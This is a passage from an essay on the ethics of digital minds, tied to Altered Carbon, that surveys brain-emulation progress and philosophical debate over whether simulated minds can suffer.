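In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom complains that people discuss how AI affects humans but largely ignore how humans affect AI. Nathan Rourke takes up the subject in his book *Mind Crime: The Moral Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics what duties do we owe a sentient digital mind*, Rourke uses "mind crime" for the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general. His usage would cover the clinic and Kovacs's treatment of Miller as well as Bostrom's careless AI.

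Protecting digital minds by law would be complicated, partly because lawmakers would have to decide how many people they were protecting. Sandberg told Live Science that contracts, marriages and elections would need new rules. If someone is copied after signing a contract or committing a crime, it isn't clear whether both copies are bound by the contract or guilty of the crime. Someone could also copy himself to get extra votes. Bay City avoids most of these problems by banning double sleeving. The ban is workable there because copies are rare, but enforcing it still means erasing somebody, and in a society with millions of copies it would mean mass killing.

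There is no clear evidence that *Altered Carbon* influenced work on suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor cite fiction, including *Westworld*, *Black Mirror* and Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), but not Morgan. Daniel opens his talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* with *Black Mirror*. Prisco and Seel show only that some people interested in uploading had read Morgan and found his novels a useful illustration.

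### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found substantial progress, most of it on very small brains. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

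Scientists now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to pick out single electrical pulses, and most wiring diagrams lack the molecular information that helps determine how neurons affect each other. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging all the neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that checking the results by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

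Mapping a brain in this way also destroys it, because scientists have to remove it and slice it up, whereas Morgan's stack records people as they live. The first human emulation would probably begin with a death, and Sandberg likens the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulated fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years and hopes eventually to simulate a human brain, but had not released its new work linking the brain to the body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that the original scan left out the fly's body, so Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons and used ready-made movement patterns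 instead. The virtual fly also can't form long-term memories, so if it could suffer, it would be unable to remember most of what people had done to it.

That September, people online were using a newly released map of the male fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. One Reddit user suggested they were torturing the fly. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement.

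Tuthill and three colleagues showed how misleading such demonstrations can be in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but the researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" and say it taught them nothing about either animal.

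### Whether a simulated mind can suffer

If a worm's brain can appear to walk like a fly, a simulated captive might scream convincingly without anyone being in pain. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and perhaps a simulation of pain doesn't hurt anyone either.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of, reply that pain is more like arithmetic than like rain, since a simulated calculator really does add. On their view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature cry out, pull away and dread being hurt again, so a machine with such a state would be in pain.

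David Chalmers supported a version of this view in 1995 with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace the pianist's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She talks and plays as before, and if she breaks her hand, she complains of pain just as she would have before. If chips can't support feeling, either her pain disappears when one particular neuron is replaced, or it gradually fades while she sincerely insists it is as bad as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she would still feel the pain.

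His argument would apply to a faithful emulation, but not to the digital sphinx or the diary, because neither works internally like the original. Some neuroscientists reject it even for emulations. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch think feeling depends on the physical structure of the machine, so a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would feel nothing.

Morgan has Kovacs narrate the torture himself, which makes it hard to believe that nobody felt anything in the virtual room. A sceptic could still say that nobody did, and that Kovacs woke up in Ryker's body with memories of pain that never happened. Kovacs could not tell the difference. But he would be suffering from those memories now, in a living body, so the clinic would have hurt him even on the sceptic's view, though much less than he thinks.

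Sandberg told Live Science that people may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. The answer might not settle much, because an accurate emulation of the pianist would reproduce the processes that make her say yes, and so would say yes whether or not it felt anything. Sandberg also expected people to disagree about whether software can suffer and to have no easy way to prove it, and so far he has been right. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report. Mineault is probably right about the flies, but no accepted test could confirm it.

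In the meantime, Sandberg advises assuming that emulations can suffer. Virtual painkillers would take little effort to provide, and if an emulated mouse turned out to feel nothing, only that effort would be wasted. The case gets stronger as the numbers grow. If there is a one in a hundred chance that simulated people can suffer, torturing a million of them is, on average, as bad as torturing ten thousand people for certain.

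Believing too readily that digital minds are conscious could also be disastrous. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* warns of a future full of machines that seem to have projects and to love each other but feel nothing, so nobody would be there to enjoy it. If minds in virtual also felt nothing in Morgan's world, a family who moved there to escape death would already be dead, and their friends could visit them for years without noticing.
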